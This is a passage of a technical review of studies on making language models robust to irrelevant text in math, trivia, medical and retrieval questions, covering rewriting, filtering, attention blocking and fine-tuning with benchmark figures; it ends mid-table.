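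In the candy problem described earlier, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then adds 10 more. Llama 2 70B included Max's 1,000 books in its equation, 1000 + 3x + 10 = 3(5) + 10, and got 328 after a sign error. With System 2 Attention, the first call copied the sentences about Mary and Megan word for word, left out the information about Max, and added the question "How many pieces of candy does Mary have in total?" From that text the model calculated 3 × 5 = 15 and 15 + 10 = 25.

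On GSM-IC problems with in-topic distractors, rewriting the problem to remove irrelevant text raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. With distractors drawn at random from the benchmark, the gain was about 12 points. Instructing the model to ignore irrelevant parts gave no consistent gain on either set.

The paper's text doesn't report clean accuracy on math, so the share of the gap between clean and distracted accuracy that rewriting closed can't be calculated exactly. The 9.6-point gain on in-topic distractors closed at least 20% of it, because clean accuracy can't exceed 100%. The true share is probably higher, since a model that solves about half of the distracted problems is unlikely to solve every clean one. The model still got almost four in ten of these problems wrong after rewriting them.

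### Removing a user's opinion

Rewriting did better on trivia questions in which the distractor was the user's opinion. In one prompt, the user asks which American actor performs with the band Dogstar and adds, "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." Llama 2 answered Depp and described his role in the band. After rewriting the question without the opinion, it answered Keanu Reeves. Weston and Sukhbaatar used 200 such prompts and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The gaps closed below are calculated from their accuracies.

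| What the model answered from | Accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Question with the opinion | 62.8 | 0% |
| Question with the opinion, plus an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7 | 46% |
| Original text and the rewrite together | 74.5 | 61% |
| Rewrite alone | 80.3 | 91% |
| Question without the opinion (clean) | 82.0 | – |

Some of the opinions were correct, and the model tended to copy them, scoring higher than on the clean question. This still happened with the instruction, where accuracy was 92% when the user suggested the right answer and 38% when the user suggested a wrong one, compared with 82% on clean questions. Some of the 71.7% therefore came from copying correct suggestions. With the rewrite alone, accuracy stayed close to the clean level for every kind of opinion, dropping slightly when the suggestion was wrong.

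### Why spotting the distractor is not enough

Accuracy was 74.5% when the prompt included both the original query and the complete rewrite, 5.8 points lower than with the rewrite alone. This happened even though the prompt labeled the original query "possibly biased" and asked the model to answer from the unbiased context. A language model gives some weight to all the earlier text in the prompt when it writes an answer, and even a small weight on the opinion in the query can change the answer. Weston and Sukhbaatar conclude that attention has to be "hard", giving irrelevant text no weight at all. The 5.8-point difference is only about 12 of the 200 questions, so this test is modest evidence on its own.

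Other studies support this conclusion. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 whether math problems contained irrelevant information and, if so, what it was. With chain of thought, the model solved 538 problems when they were clean but got them wrong when they contained a distractor. It correctly identified the distractor in 378 (70%) of these problems when asked.

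A model can also dismiss a distractor in its reasoning and still use it. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical question in which a patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers. The correct answer is smudge cells, a type of damaged blood cell. Llama 3.1 8B called the parrot a red herring in its chain of thought, then treated it as a clue and chose teardrop cells.

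*Lost in the Noise* found that on simple arithmetic problems with related but irrelevant text added, models put far more attention on the distractor when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. This is a correlation, so the attention might be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. Hong and colleagues tested causation by blocking all attention to a distractor they had planted in medical questions. Averaged over four models, accuracy rose from about 41% to 64.4%, compared with 64.8% on clean questions (calculated from their results).

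They also planted sentences that hinted at the correct answer. Blocking attention to these sentences removed the benefit of the hint and gave 65.0% accuracy, near the clean level, as expected if the models ignored the sentence. Switching off the parts of the model that earlier research had linked to distraction raised accuracy with misleading sentences to 58.8%, but lowered accuracy with correct hints from 78.5% to 32.9%. The models had started avoiding whichever answer the added sentence pointed to, which would have looked like a partial fix in a test with only misleading sentences.

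### Filtering math problems

Jiang and colleagues built a set of problems called GSMIR because GSM-IC's distractors barely affected GPT-3.5. They took 500 problems from GSM8K and added irrelevant sentences more closely related to each problem's story. For example, in a problem where Enrique sells 6 shirts, they added that he thinks selling an average of 7 a day is the best way to maximize profit.

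Their filter uses three calls. The model first splits the problem into clauses and judges whether each is irrelevant, guided by worked examples of the same analysis. It then copies out the problem without the parts it flagged, and finally solves the result. Deleting the flagged text directly didn't work because the model often summarized the irrelevant information instead of quoting it, so the method has to copy the problem, much as rewriting does.

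The table gives accuracy on the distracted problems with an instruction and with the filter. The figures in brackets are the gap closed, calculated from the paper's accuracies.

| Model and prompting method | Clean, no fix | Distracted, no fix | Instruction | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, chain of thought | 79.3 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 74.9 (85%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, zero-shot chain of thought | 75.6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 71.0 (81%) |
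| GPT-3.5-Turbo, least-to-most | 73.4 | 56.8 | 55.2 | 69.9 (79%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, chain of thought | 77.8 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 64.8 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, zero-shot chain of thought | 77.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 70.2 (71%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, least-to-most | 75.9 | 56.7 | 52.4 | 72.4 (82%) |

The filter helped in all six cases. The instruction lowered accuracy in five, although Shi and colleagues had found that an instruction raised accuracy on GSM-IC. Jiang and colleagues suggest that when the distractor is close to the topic, telling a model to ignore irrelevant information makes it skip text it needs. They did not test this explanation.

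The filter rarely removed relevant text. It identified the distractor in 78.9% of problems, flagged relevant text in 2.2%, and found nothing irrelevant in the remaining 18.9%. All of these problems contained a distractor, so the 2.2% does not show how often the filter would delete something from a clean problem, where any deletion would be a mistake. Jiang and colleagues did not run the filter on clean problems, so whether and how much it would reduce accuracy on them is unknown.

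They argue that the distractors the filter missed were mostly weak, because the model still solved 45% to 57% of the problems that contained them. But without a filter, the model solved 50% to 57% of all the distracted problems with the same three prompting methods, so the missed distractors look about as harmful as the rest.

### Rewriting medical questions

The most recent direct test of System 2 Attention is by Hong and colleagues, who used it as a baseline on multiple-choice medical questions. To make the distractors hard, they had a language model write several candidate sentences for each wrong option and kept the one that most favored a wrong answer. Two PhD students checked 100 of the resulting questions and found none where the distractor changed the correct answer.

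The table compares rewriting with EXCISE, the method the paper proposes, which blocks attention to one sentence. The gap closed is again in brackets. Meerkat is Llama 3 further trained on medical material.

| Model | Clean, no fix | Clean, rewriting | Distracted, no fix | Distracted, rewriting | Distracted, EXCISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63.4 | 63.6 | 33.7 | 36.5 (9%) | 56.4 (76%) |
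| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 | 55.7 (71%) | 57.4 (80%) |
| Meerkat 8B | 63.0 | 63.9 | 37.7 | 45.8 (32%) | 59.2 (85%) |

Rewriting helped a lot with Llama 3.1 and hardly at all with Qwen3. The difference depends on whether the rewrite removed the distractor. When it didn't, the gain was at most 0.9 points. This is a basic weakness of the method, because the model misled by the distractor also decides what to keep. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information lowered accuracy on questions with distractors by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

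Rewriting did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean questions. Accuracy changed by −0.6 to +0.9 points, or at most about a dozen of the 1,273 questions, and by −0.4 to +1.1 points on a second set of clean medical questions. This is the best available evidence on how System 2 Attention affects accuracy on clean inputs, although it comes from short medical cases and small models.

EXCISE blocks attention to each sentence in turn, measures how much the lead of the model's current answer shrinks, and picks the sentence with the largest effect. It does not ask the model what is irrelevant. In a clean question, the selected sentence is often a key clinical finding, so EXCISE keeps the block only if the model's internal representation of that sentence differs from that of the rest of the case. This check reduced the loss in clean accuracy from 7.9–10.2 points to 1.5–2.1 points.

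By the break-even formula, EXCISE raises overall accuracy once about 7% to 11% of questions contain a distractor as strong as these. On an existing benchmark with weaker distractors, Llama 3.1 gained only 5.0 points, which raises the break-even share to about 30%. EXCISE also requires access to the model's internals and a fixed list of answers, so it can't be used on models available only through a provider's interface or on open-ended math problems.

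Hong and colleagues also tested I³C, a 2024 prompting method in which the model identifies irrelevant conditions before it reasons. Compared with plain chain of thought, I³C lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 5.5 points on inputs with distractors and by 0.7 to 8.0 points on clean inputs, and it took three to five times as long.

### Filtering retrieved passages

Distractors also come from search, because many systems retrieve a passage from the web or a document collection and put it before the question, and that passage may be irrelevant. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, compared a filter for such passages with fine-tuning, using Llama 2 13B.

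In one example, the question is who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The search returns a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a different character. Llama 2 answers correctly without the passage and wrongly with it.

Their filter has the model answer twice, once with the passage and once without. A small classifier then estimates the probability that the passage supports the answer written with it. If the probability is at least 50%, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise, it uses the one written without the passage. For questions that need several steps, the passages must also support each intermediate answer.

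The fine-tuning data consisted of 1,000 examples from Natural Questions (single-step questions), 500 from 2WikiMQA (questions that need several facts) and 414 from StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need unstated reasoning steps). Each training passage was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage. Training took at most 3.5 hours per model on one GPU.

The table shows scores on 500 questions from each benchmark. For the fine-tuned rows, the "no passage" score comes from a model trained and tested without passages.

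| Benchmark | Method | No passage | Top search result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No fix | 29.6 | 41.0 | 28.2 |
| | Filter | 29.6 | 38.4 | 29.6 |
| | Fine-tuning | 34.1 | 45.7 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | No fix | 32.0 | 56.0 | 27.0 |
| | Filter | 32.0 | 39.9 | 32.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 42.2 | 66.9 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | No fix | 65.6 | 62.1 | 58.4 |
| | Filter | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
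| | Fine-tuning | 69.8 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The filter returned every score to its no-passage level when the passages were random, but it also discarded useful passages. On 2WikiMQA, the top search result raised the score by 24.0 points without the filter and by 7.9 points with it. Because the filter gained 5.0 points on random passages and lost 16.1 points on useful ones, it would raise the average score on 2WikiMQA only if more than about 76% of the passages were random. On StrategyQA, where even the top search result lowered the score, the filter helped with both random passages and top search results.

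The filter is too strict partly because the classifier makes mistakes. Yoran and colleagues examined up to 25 questions per benchmark in which the passage had led to a correct answer but the classifier rated it as giving little support. In about half, the passage did support the answer. In at least a third of the rest, the passage didn't directly state the answer, and the model may have combined it with facts learned in training.

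Fine-tuning avoided this tradeoff on the three benchmarks used for training. With random passages, the model scored within a point of a fine-tuned model that used no passages, and the top search result still added 11.6 points on Natural Questions and 24.7 on 2WikiMQA. When given random passages, a model trained only on top search results scored 2.4 to 4.1 points lower than the one whose training data also included irrelevant passages.

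Part of fine-tuning's lead over the filter comes from practice on the benchmarks themselves, since training without any passages raised the score on 2WikiMQA from 32.0 to 42.2. On Bamboogle, a set of 120 multi-step questions not used for training, fine-tuning beat the filter with the top search result but not with random passages. With the top search result, the fine-tuned model scored 64.7, against 55.9 with the filter and 68.0 for the unfixed model. With random passages, it scored 43.6, against 47.4 with the filter and 39.5 for the unfixed model.

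On Natural Questions with the top search result, the fine-tuned 13B model scored 45.7, while Llama 2 70B without fine-tuning scored 42.4 at best. With random passages, the 70B model with the filter scored higher (38.2 against 33.8), mostly because it knew more answers to begin with. Fine-tuning also uses less compute per question, since the filter needs two answers plus the classifier.

### What copying the input costs

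The rewrite copies out the relevant text, so the extra call takes little compute for a four-sentence math problem but a lot for a long document. Hong and colleagues measured 3.2 to 4.2 seconds per question with rewriting and about 0.04 seconds without it. This 80- to 100-fold slowdown would be smaller in most uses, because the models answering without rewriting only picked a letter and wrote no reasoning. With chain of thought, the same models took 2.0 to 6.1 seconds per question, and adding the rewrite would multiply that time by roughly 1.5 to 2.5.

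Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest saving compute by having the model write only the parts to leave out, rather than the text that remains. For the candy problem, the output would be one sentence about Max's books instead of three sentences about candy.

Copying can also introduce errors. The researchers noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off the end of a long text such as a poem, but didn't measure how often. One of their examples shows a subtler problem. A user asked for brief comments on an argument about renewable energy, and the rewrite removed the opinion in the prompt but also replaced the request with questions about renewable energy's limitations and economic challenges.

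Neither Weston and Sukhbaatar nor Jiang and colleagues tested their methods on clean math problems. The nearest evidence comes from *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which tested general rephrasing on ordinary math problems with three reasoning-trained models. The rephrasing was meant to keep the whole problem, so the test measures the risk of rewording but not the risk of deleting a needed fact.

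One of the paper's baselines rephrased every problem once and took a vote over five answers. Compared with a six-answer vote on the original wording, accuracy on GSM8K went from 95.8% to 95.4% for Qwen3 8B, from 95.5% to 93.5% for Qwen3 4B, and from 87.5% to 89.0% for a Llama 8B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These small changes suggest that rephrasing an easy problem lowers accuracy by a couple of points at most, even with one fewer vote.

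Lin and colleagues also report that rewriting lowers accuracy on easy problems, which they define as those the model solved in a single attempt, and raises it on hard ones, which it failed. Even a second attempt at the same wording would tend to get some of the easy problems wrong and some of the hard ones right, so this pattern is weak evidence that rewriting itself lowers accuracy. They do note, however, that a rewrite can change a problem's meaning or add a wrong assumption.

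The paper's own method rewrites the problem only when the model's answers disagree. It samples two answers and accepts them if they match. If they don't, it samples two more, and if those match, it takes a vote over all four. If the second pair also disagrees, it rewrites the problem and answers again. Qwen3 8B averaged 75.8% on seven math benchmarks with this method, compared with 68.9% with a six-answer vote.

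This approach would limit the accuracy lost on clean inputs, because most easy problems would never reach the rewriting step. But it could miss the problems that need rewriting most. If a distractor leads the model to the same wrong answer twice, as the stray $10 rent might in Lucy's problem, the answers match and the method accepts them.

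## What does training on problems with irrelevant information change?

Training changes the model itself, so it needs no extra calls when the model answers. Rewriting the problem instead depends on a model that the distractor may already have misled. On problems similar to those used in training, the best training methods recover roughly 70% to 90% of the accuracy lost to distractors, with little or no loss on clean inputs. The gains are much smaller on longer problems and on some unfamiliar distractors.

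### Making the training examples

Researchers start with problems whose answers they know and add text that doesn't change the answers. They then need solutions for the model to imitate. *Cutting Through the Noise* did this for PROBLEMATHIC, a dataset of math word problems with and without irrelevant numbers. A language model added the numbers under three rules. A new quantity couldn't be derived from the existing ones, share a unit with them or give new numerical information about them.

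In one training problem, a shop has 600 bags of dog food and 327 bags of cat food, and the task is to find how many more bags of dog food it has. The added irrelevant numbers are the weight of the dog food (50 kg) and of everything together (100 kg). GPT-4 wrote the target solution, which first explains that the weight is irrelevant, then lists the relevant quantities and subtracts to get 273.

The generator did not always follow the rules. Two of the researchers graded 310 generated problems and found that the added number gave away part of the solution in 18% of them and made the stated answer wrong in 6%. They removed the worst examples from the training set.

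Yang and colleagues studied strong distractors with the benchmark GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context). Their target solutions instead never mention the distractors, like the worked example that ignores Liz's peaches. Neither study compares the two kinds of solution.

Other training sets cover more than math. *Lost in the Noise* built one by adding random documents, unrelated chats and hard negatives (distractors written to look relevant) to a general training collection from Nvidia. Yoran and colleagues mixed relevant and irrelevant search results in theirs. Al Nazi and colleagues added no distractors and instead trained models to write out each solution as a graph of calculations.

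Researchers also have to choose how many clean examples to include. Training only on problems with irrelevant information might teach a model to look for information to discard even when all of it is relevant, so several studies compare training on clean problems, problems with irrelevant information, and a mix of both.

### How GSM-DC builds and scores a problem

GSM-DC starts from a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The graph has no loops, so a program can order the quantities and calculate each one from those before it. The program then picks out the quantities needed for the answer, which form the solution path.

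The program turns unused quantities into distractors. It may calculate a distractor from quantities on the solution path, but nothing on the path depends on a distractor, so the answer can't change. The program then uses a template to write each relationship as a sentence and shuffles the relevant and irrelevant sentences together.

In a two-step example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that. The Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets, but this is irrelevant because the question asks only about the Science Park. The answer is 4. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic is modulo 5, so each result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 5 (4 × 4 = 16 becomes 1).

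The number of distractors sets the difficulty. For two-step problems, "light" means up to two distractors, "medium" means three or four, and "hard" means at least five. These cutoffs fall for longer problems because longer solutions leave less room in the graph for distractors. For problems with 11 or more steps, the light setting has no distractors.

A program reads each written solution and gives it three scores:

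- Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities already defined.
- Path accuracy requires the solution to use all the necessary quantities and no others, whether or not the arithmetic is right.
- Answer accuracy checks only the final answer.

Answer accuracy is the weakest of these measures because a random guess among the five possible answers is right one time in five. Path and step accuracy also separate distraction from miscalculation. In one example, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 modulo 5 as 0 instead of 4, so it passed on path accuracy and failed on step accuracy.

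Before any training, Yang and colleagues tested six models: Grok-3-Beta, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Llama (70B, 8B and 1B). Each prompt included five worked examples and background on how the quantities were related. On five-step problems, going from one distractor to 15 cut Grok's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. These models are well behind today's, and the low scores with one distractor suggest that the unusual arithmetic and strict scoring caused many of the errors.

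The paper describes the error rate as growing with a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of about 0.49 for Grok on five-step problems. But in the quoted accuracies, error rose from 57% to 81%, which implies an exponent of about 0.13, so the accuracies are a safer guide than the formula.

### What training on GSM-DC did

The training experiments used only Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Yang and colleagues trained copies of it for 50 passes through 30,000 problems of two to 15 steps, then tested them on problems of up to 22 steps. The table gives step accuracy. The gap closed is calculated from the paper's scores, with the copy trained on clean problems as the unfixed model.

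| Training problems | Clean, 2–15 steps | Distracted, 2–15 steps | Gap closed, 2–15 steps | Clean, 16–22 steps | Distracted, 16–22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0 | 35.9 | – | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light distractors | 67.3 | 64.8 | 63% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium distractors | 69.4 | 65.8 | 65% | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard distractors | 82.3 | 78.0 | 91% | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| All three levels | 78.1 | 73.2 | 81% | 15.6 | 15.3 |

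Training on hard distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems of up to 15 steps that contained distractors, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Distractors still lowered the trained model's accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 46.0 points for the model trained on clean problems.

Training on light or medium distractors also raised accuracy a lot on distracted problems, but lowered it on clean ones by 14.6 and 12.6 points, respectively. By the break-even formula, this training would raise overall accuracy only if at least 34% (light) or 30% (medium) of problems contained distractors. Training on all three levels lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points, so its break-even share is about 9%.

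The model trained on light distractors was unexpectedly the worst of the five on clean problems of any length. Its training problems of 11 or more steps had no distractors, so it should have scored between the clean-trained model and the one trained on hard distractors. The paper gives one score for each training set and reports no repeated runs, so some of these differences could come from chance in training. Yang and colleagues conclude that harder distractors are better than more varied ones. That may be true, but the evidence is one small model and possibly one run per training set.

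They also trained on a mix of clean problems and problems from all three distractor levels. On distracted problems of up to 15 steps, this mix scored 70.0, slightly below the 73.2 from training on distracted problems alone. They don't report how the mix did on clean problems.

With distractors present, the model trained on clean problems chose the right quantities in 41.3% of problems and also got every calculation right in 35.9%. Most failures were therefore wrong choices, but 5.4% of solutions had the right path and faulty arithmetic. After training on all three levels of distractors, only 1.5% did. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that distractors disrupt calculation as well as the choice of what to calculate.

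These results come from updating all of the model's weights. The team also tried LoRA, a lower-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The model trained with LoRA was less accurate, though the difference narrowed when the training problems contained distractors.

### Searching through partial solutions

The paper's other fix works while the model is answering. The trained model writes several candidates for the next piece of the solution, each ending at a semicolon or period. A second model, called a process reward model, scores each partial solution, and the trained model continues only the best ones until a solution is complete.

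To train the scoring model, Yang and colleagues collected solutions to about 6,000 problems of up to 15 steps. A program found the first mistake in each solution and labeled that piece and everything after it as wrong. This labeling is easy in GSM-DC because a program can check every step, but it is much harder for ordinary prose.

The table gives step accuracy on distracted problems without and with the search.

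| Training problems | 2–15 steps, no search | 2–15 steps, search | 16–22 steps, no search | 16–22 steps, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.9 | 36.4 | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| Medium distractors | 65.8 | 70.1 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| Hard distractors | 78.0 | 79.5 | 18.6 | 24.2 |

On shorter problems, training on hard distractors added 42.0 points to the clean-trained model's accuracy, while the search added 0.5. One possible reason is that the search can only choose among steps the model generates, and a model trained without distractors may keep generating the same wrong ones.

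On longer problems, training on hard distractors raised accuracy from 13.2% to 18.6%, and adding the search raised it by a similar amount, to 24.2%. The paper's headline gain of 6.29 points comes from the model trained on medium distractors. Even with the search, that model was only about as accurate as the model trained on clean problems without it.

The paper doesn't report how many extra tokens the search generated. In its illustration, the search considers four candidates at each point, keeps two, and extends each in two ways. If the experiments used those settings, the model wrote about four times as many tokens as for a single solution, and the scoring model added further compute. Yang and colleagues did not compare the search with a four-sample vote, which would take similar compute, or report the search's effect on clean problems.

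### Fine-tuning on distracting numbers

*Cutting Through the Noise* fine-tuned three models from 2023 (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B) on PROBLEMATHIC. The training sets had 1,313 simple problems, which need one operation, and 613 complex problems, which need several. The scores below are averages over the three models, calculated from the paper's table.

| Problem set | Training problems | Clean accuracy | Distracted accuracy |
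|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clean | 57.1 | 47.0 |
| | Distracted | 56.7 | 54.1 |
| | Both | 56.9 | 48.8 |
| Complex | Clean | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| | Distracted | 27.7 | 28.5 |
| | Both | 25.0 | 21.5 |

On simple problems, training on examples with irrelevant information closed 70% of the accuracy gap between clean and distracting inputs, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. On complex problems, it raised accuracy by 7.1 points on distracting inputs and by 1.8 points on clean ones. The 7.1-point gain was 156% of the original gap, partly because that gap was only 4.5 points.

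The paper reports a gain of 8.19 points on simple distracted problems. That number matches the table only if it uses each model's result from its best training set, which for Llama 2 13B was the combined one. When all three models are trained on the distracted set, the average gain is 7.1 points. Mistral gained 14.8 points and Llama 2 13B lost 1.6.

Individual models' accuracy on clean inputs also changed more than the averages show. On complex clean problems, distracted training lowered Mistral's accuracy by 4.9 points and raised Llama 2 13B's by 8.3. The test sets are small, so the true average effect on clean inputs could easily be a gain or loss of a few points. These figures compare two kinds of fine-tuning. The paper gives no scores for the three models before fine-tuning, so the total effect of the training is unknown.

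Training on the combined set barely improved accuracy on distracted problems, although the set included every distracted training problem. In GSM-DC, adding clean problems lowered accuracy on distracted problems by only about 3 points. Neither paper explains the difference, so it is still unclear how much clean data to mix in.

### Training on distractors the model writes itself

More recent work replaces the fixed set of distractors with ones that change during training. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning in which one model writes misleading hints and learns to solve problems despite them.

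For each problem, the model first writes eight solutions to the clean version. It also writes two hints designed to lead a solver astray, then solves the problem eight times with each hint. Correct solutions earn a reward. A hint earns

reward = (share solved without the hint) − (share solved with it)

If the model solves the clean problem seven times out of eight and the same problem with the hint three times out of eight, the reward for the hint is 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5. The reward is zero if the model can't solve the problem even without the hint, so training focuses on problems where the hint causes the error.

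The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of hard math problems, mostly from competitions, tested without hints. Standard reinforcement learning had the same training budget.

| Model | Before training | Standard reinforcement learning | Training with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.9 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training with distractors did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and it beat ordinary training on clean problems by 3.8 to 5.9 points. On Qwen3 4B, its lead over a second standard method was smaller, at 4.3 points. They also tried fixed hints, written in advance by either the model itself or Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These helped less than hints that kept changing, apparently because the model learned to overcome the fixed ones.

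### How far the gains carry over

Trained models fail most clearly on problems longer than those in their training data. In an early test, Yang and colleagues trained on problems of two to seven steps, and accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. Extending the training to 15 steps raised this limit but did not remove it. The model trained on all three levels of distractors scored 73.2 on problems with distractors of up to 15 steps, 33.3 at 16 steps and 6.3 at 22.

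The advantage over the clean-trained model also shrank, from 11.3 points at 16 steps to an average of 0.7 points from 17 to 22 steps (calculated from the paper's scores). Every version of the model struggled with the longest problems even without distractors, so distraction was no longer the main obstacle.

Training on hard distractors also worked well for light ones. On problems of up to 15 steps, the model trained on hard distractors scored 78.4 with light ones and 76.3 with hard ones. The model trained on light distractors scored 67.2 and 60.6, respectively. But all of these problems used the same templates and the same distractor generator, so the results don't show how the model would do with an irrelevant sentence in ordinary English.

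PROBLEMATHIC's test distractors differ a little more from its training distractors, because people wrote them by hand. Some break the rules the generator was supposed to follow. For instance, one problem asks how much more brown sugar than white sugar Victor used for brownies, and also gives the amounts of both he used for cookies. The paper doesn't score each type of distractor separately, so it's unclear whether the training helped with this type.

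Training on problems with distractors raised the same three models' average accuracy on MultiArith, an existing set of arithmetic problems, from 22.8 to 32.3 when distractors were added, and lowered it from 30.2 to 29.6 on the clean problems. The gain may overstate how well the training generalizes, because the same generator produced the distractors for training and testing. The problems may also overlap, since PROBLEMATHIC drew some of its problems from the work that introduced MultiArith.

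Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of unfamiliar distractors. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write new distractors for three benchmarks and measured how much these lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy.

| Benchmark | Loss before training | Loss after training with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GSMIR (grade-school math) | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 19.03 | 16.21 |

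Training on misleading math hints roughly halved the accuracy loss on MMLU and cut it by 15% on OpenBookQA, even though neither is mainly a math test. It made no difference on GSMIR, the set that Jiang and colleagues built, but the loss there was small to start with. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on clean problems for the same time, so some of the improvement on MMLU and OpenBookQA could come from reinforcement learning in general.

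Irrelevant text can also differ from the training data in length. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) fine-tuned a 7B reasoning-trained model on examples with and without irrelevant text. About a quarter of the examples were unchanged, and the rest began with a passage of Shakespeare or unrelated conversation, up to 16,000 tokens in all. The model's score on clean math problems rose from 94.5 to 96.1, but they did not compare it with a model given the same amount of extra training on clean examples.

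With 16,000 tokens of unrelated conversation before the problem, accuracy rose from 92.2% to 94.5%, closing the whole gap. With 32,000 tokens, it rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%, closing 13% of the gap. With 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare instead, accuracy rose 2.4 points, closing 77% of the gap. Each score is based on 500 problems, so a one-point difference is only five problems.

### When training uses less compute than a vote

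A 20-sample vote needs 19 extra solutions for every question, while training uses its extra compute only once. The number of questions at which training starts to save compute is

break-even questions = training compute / (19 × compute for one solution)

The GSM-DC training run gives a rough example. Its 30,000 problems and 50 passes make 1.5 million training examples. Suppose that each has 500 tokens, counting the problem and its solution, and that training on a token takes three times the compute of generating one, because the model has to process the token and then work out how to adjust its weights. The run then takes the equivalent of

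1,500,000 × 500 × 3 = 2.25 billion generated tokens

If a solution is 200 tokens long, a 20-sample vote uses 19 × 200 = 3,800 extra tokens per question, and training uses less total compute than the vote after about 590,000 questions. A five-sample vote needs only four extra solutions, so training uses less compute only after about 2.8 million questions.

The amount of training affects this calculation the most. *Cutting Through the Noise* made only two training passes over its 1,313 simple problems. Under the same assumptions, that run would use less compute overall than a 20-sample vote after about 1,000 questions, not counting the compute GPT-4 used to write the target solutions.

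Reinforcement learning also requires generating the solutions used for training. Zhang and colleagues ran about 200 rounds of 256 problems with 24 solutions per problem, or roughly 1.2 million solutions in total. If each solution takes one unit of compute to write and three to train on, and is as long as the ones users will ask for, the break-even point is about 260,000 questions. This estimate is probably too high, because their method skips some of the training and drops problems the model has mastered.

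These estimates assume that the vote and the trained model are equally accurate, which no study here has tested on the same problems. They also count only one training run. At 10,000 questions a day, one GSM-DC run would take about two months, or 590,000 questions, to save as much compute as it used. A team that trained five versions to find the best mix of distractors, as Yang and colleagues did, would need about 3 million questions. The team would have to train again if it switched to a new model.

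## Can a small trained model match a reasoning model with fewer tokens?

Al Nazi and colleagues' method, DAGGER, trains Google's Gemma 3 to write its solution as a graph of quantities and operations, and a program calculates the answer from the graph. On Bangla word problems, the 12-billion-parameter (12B) version came within 2 points of the reasoning-trained Qwen 3 8B in overall accuracy and wrote about a ninth as many tokens. The two models are much closer in accuracy on easy problems than on harder ones, and the 4B version of DAGGER falls far short of Qwen's accuracy.

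### The Bangla benchmark

The clean problems are Bangla translations from two existing sets: 250 from MGSM, which draws on GSM8K, and 1,000 from MSVAMP, which draws on SVAMP. For each problem, a language model wrote one to three distractor sentences and chose where to insert them, leaving the original wording alone. It did this three times, once for each type of distractor. One problem says that Julia played tag with 18 children on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, and asks how many more she played with on Monday. Its distractors include:

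- Related entity, a number for the same kind of thing but about someone else: Julia's younger sister played hide-and-seek with 12 children on Wednesday.
- Orthogonal attribute, a property that the question doesn't ask about: Monday's game took an hour.
- Null-effect event, something that fell through or never happened: Julia thought about inviting 5 more children on Monday but didn't.

Related-entity distractors caused the most errors, with error rates of 46% to 94% across the model types tested, compared with 24% to 81% for orthogonal attributes and 27% to 86% for null-effect events.

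GPT-4.1 checked that each altered problem kept its original answer, and then a native Bangla speaker with mathematical training reviewed it. Of 3,750 possible problems, 3,685 passed both checks. They contain 2.7 irrelevant quantities on average, so they have more distracting material than GSM-IC problems, which have one added sentence each.

Some unclear problems got through, including a version of Julia's problem which adds that another 15 children came to the field to play on Tuesday. The expected answer is still 18 − 10 = 8, but a careful reader could conclude that Julia played with 25 children that day. Problems like this make the accuracy lost to distractors look larger than it is.

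### Solving a problem as a graph

Each node in the graph is either a number or an operation on other nodes. The model also marks each node as a distractor or not. In one test problem, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2 and packs the rest into bags of 2. The added sentences mention 50 lollipops on sale at a store, 18 that belong to Jean's sister, and a friend, Mimi, who eats 3 a day. This is the trained model's graph, without two final nodes that round the result down and label it as the answer:

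| Node | Content | Distractor? |
|---|---|---|
| Jean's lollipops | 30 | No |
| Store's lollipops | 50 | Yes |
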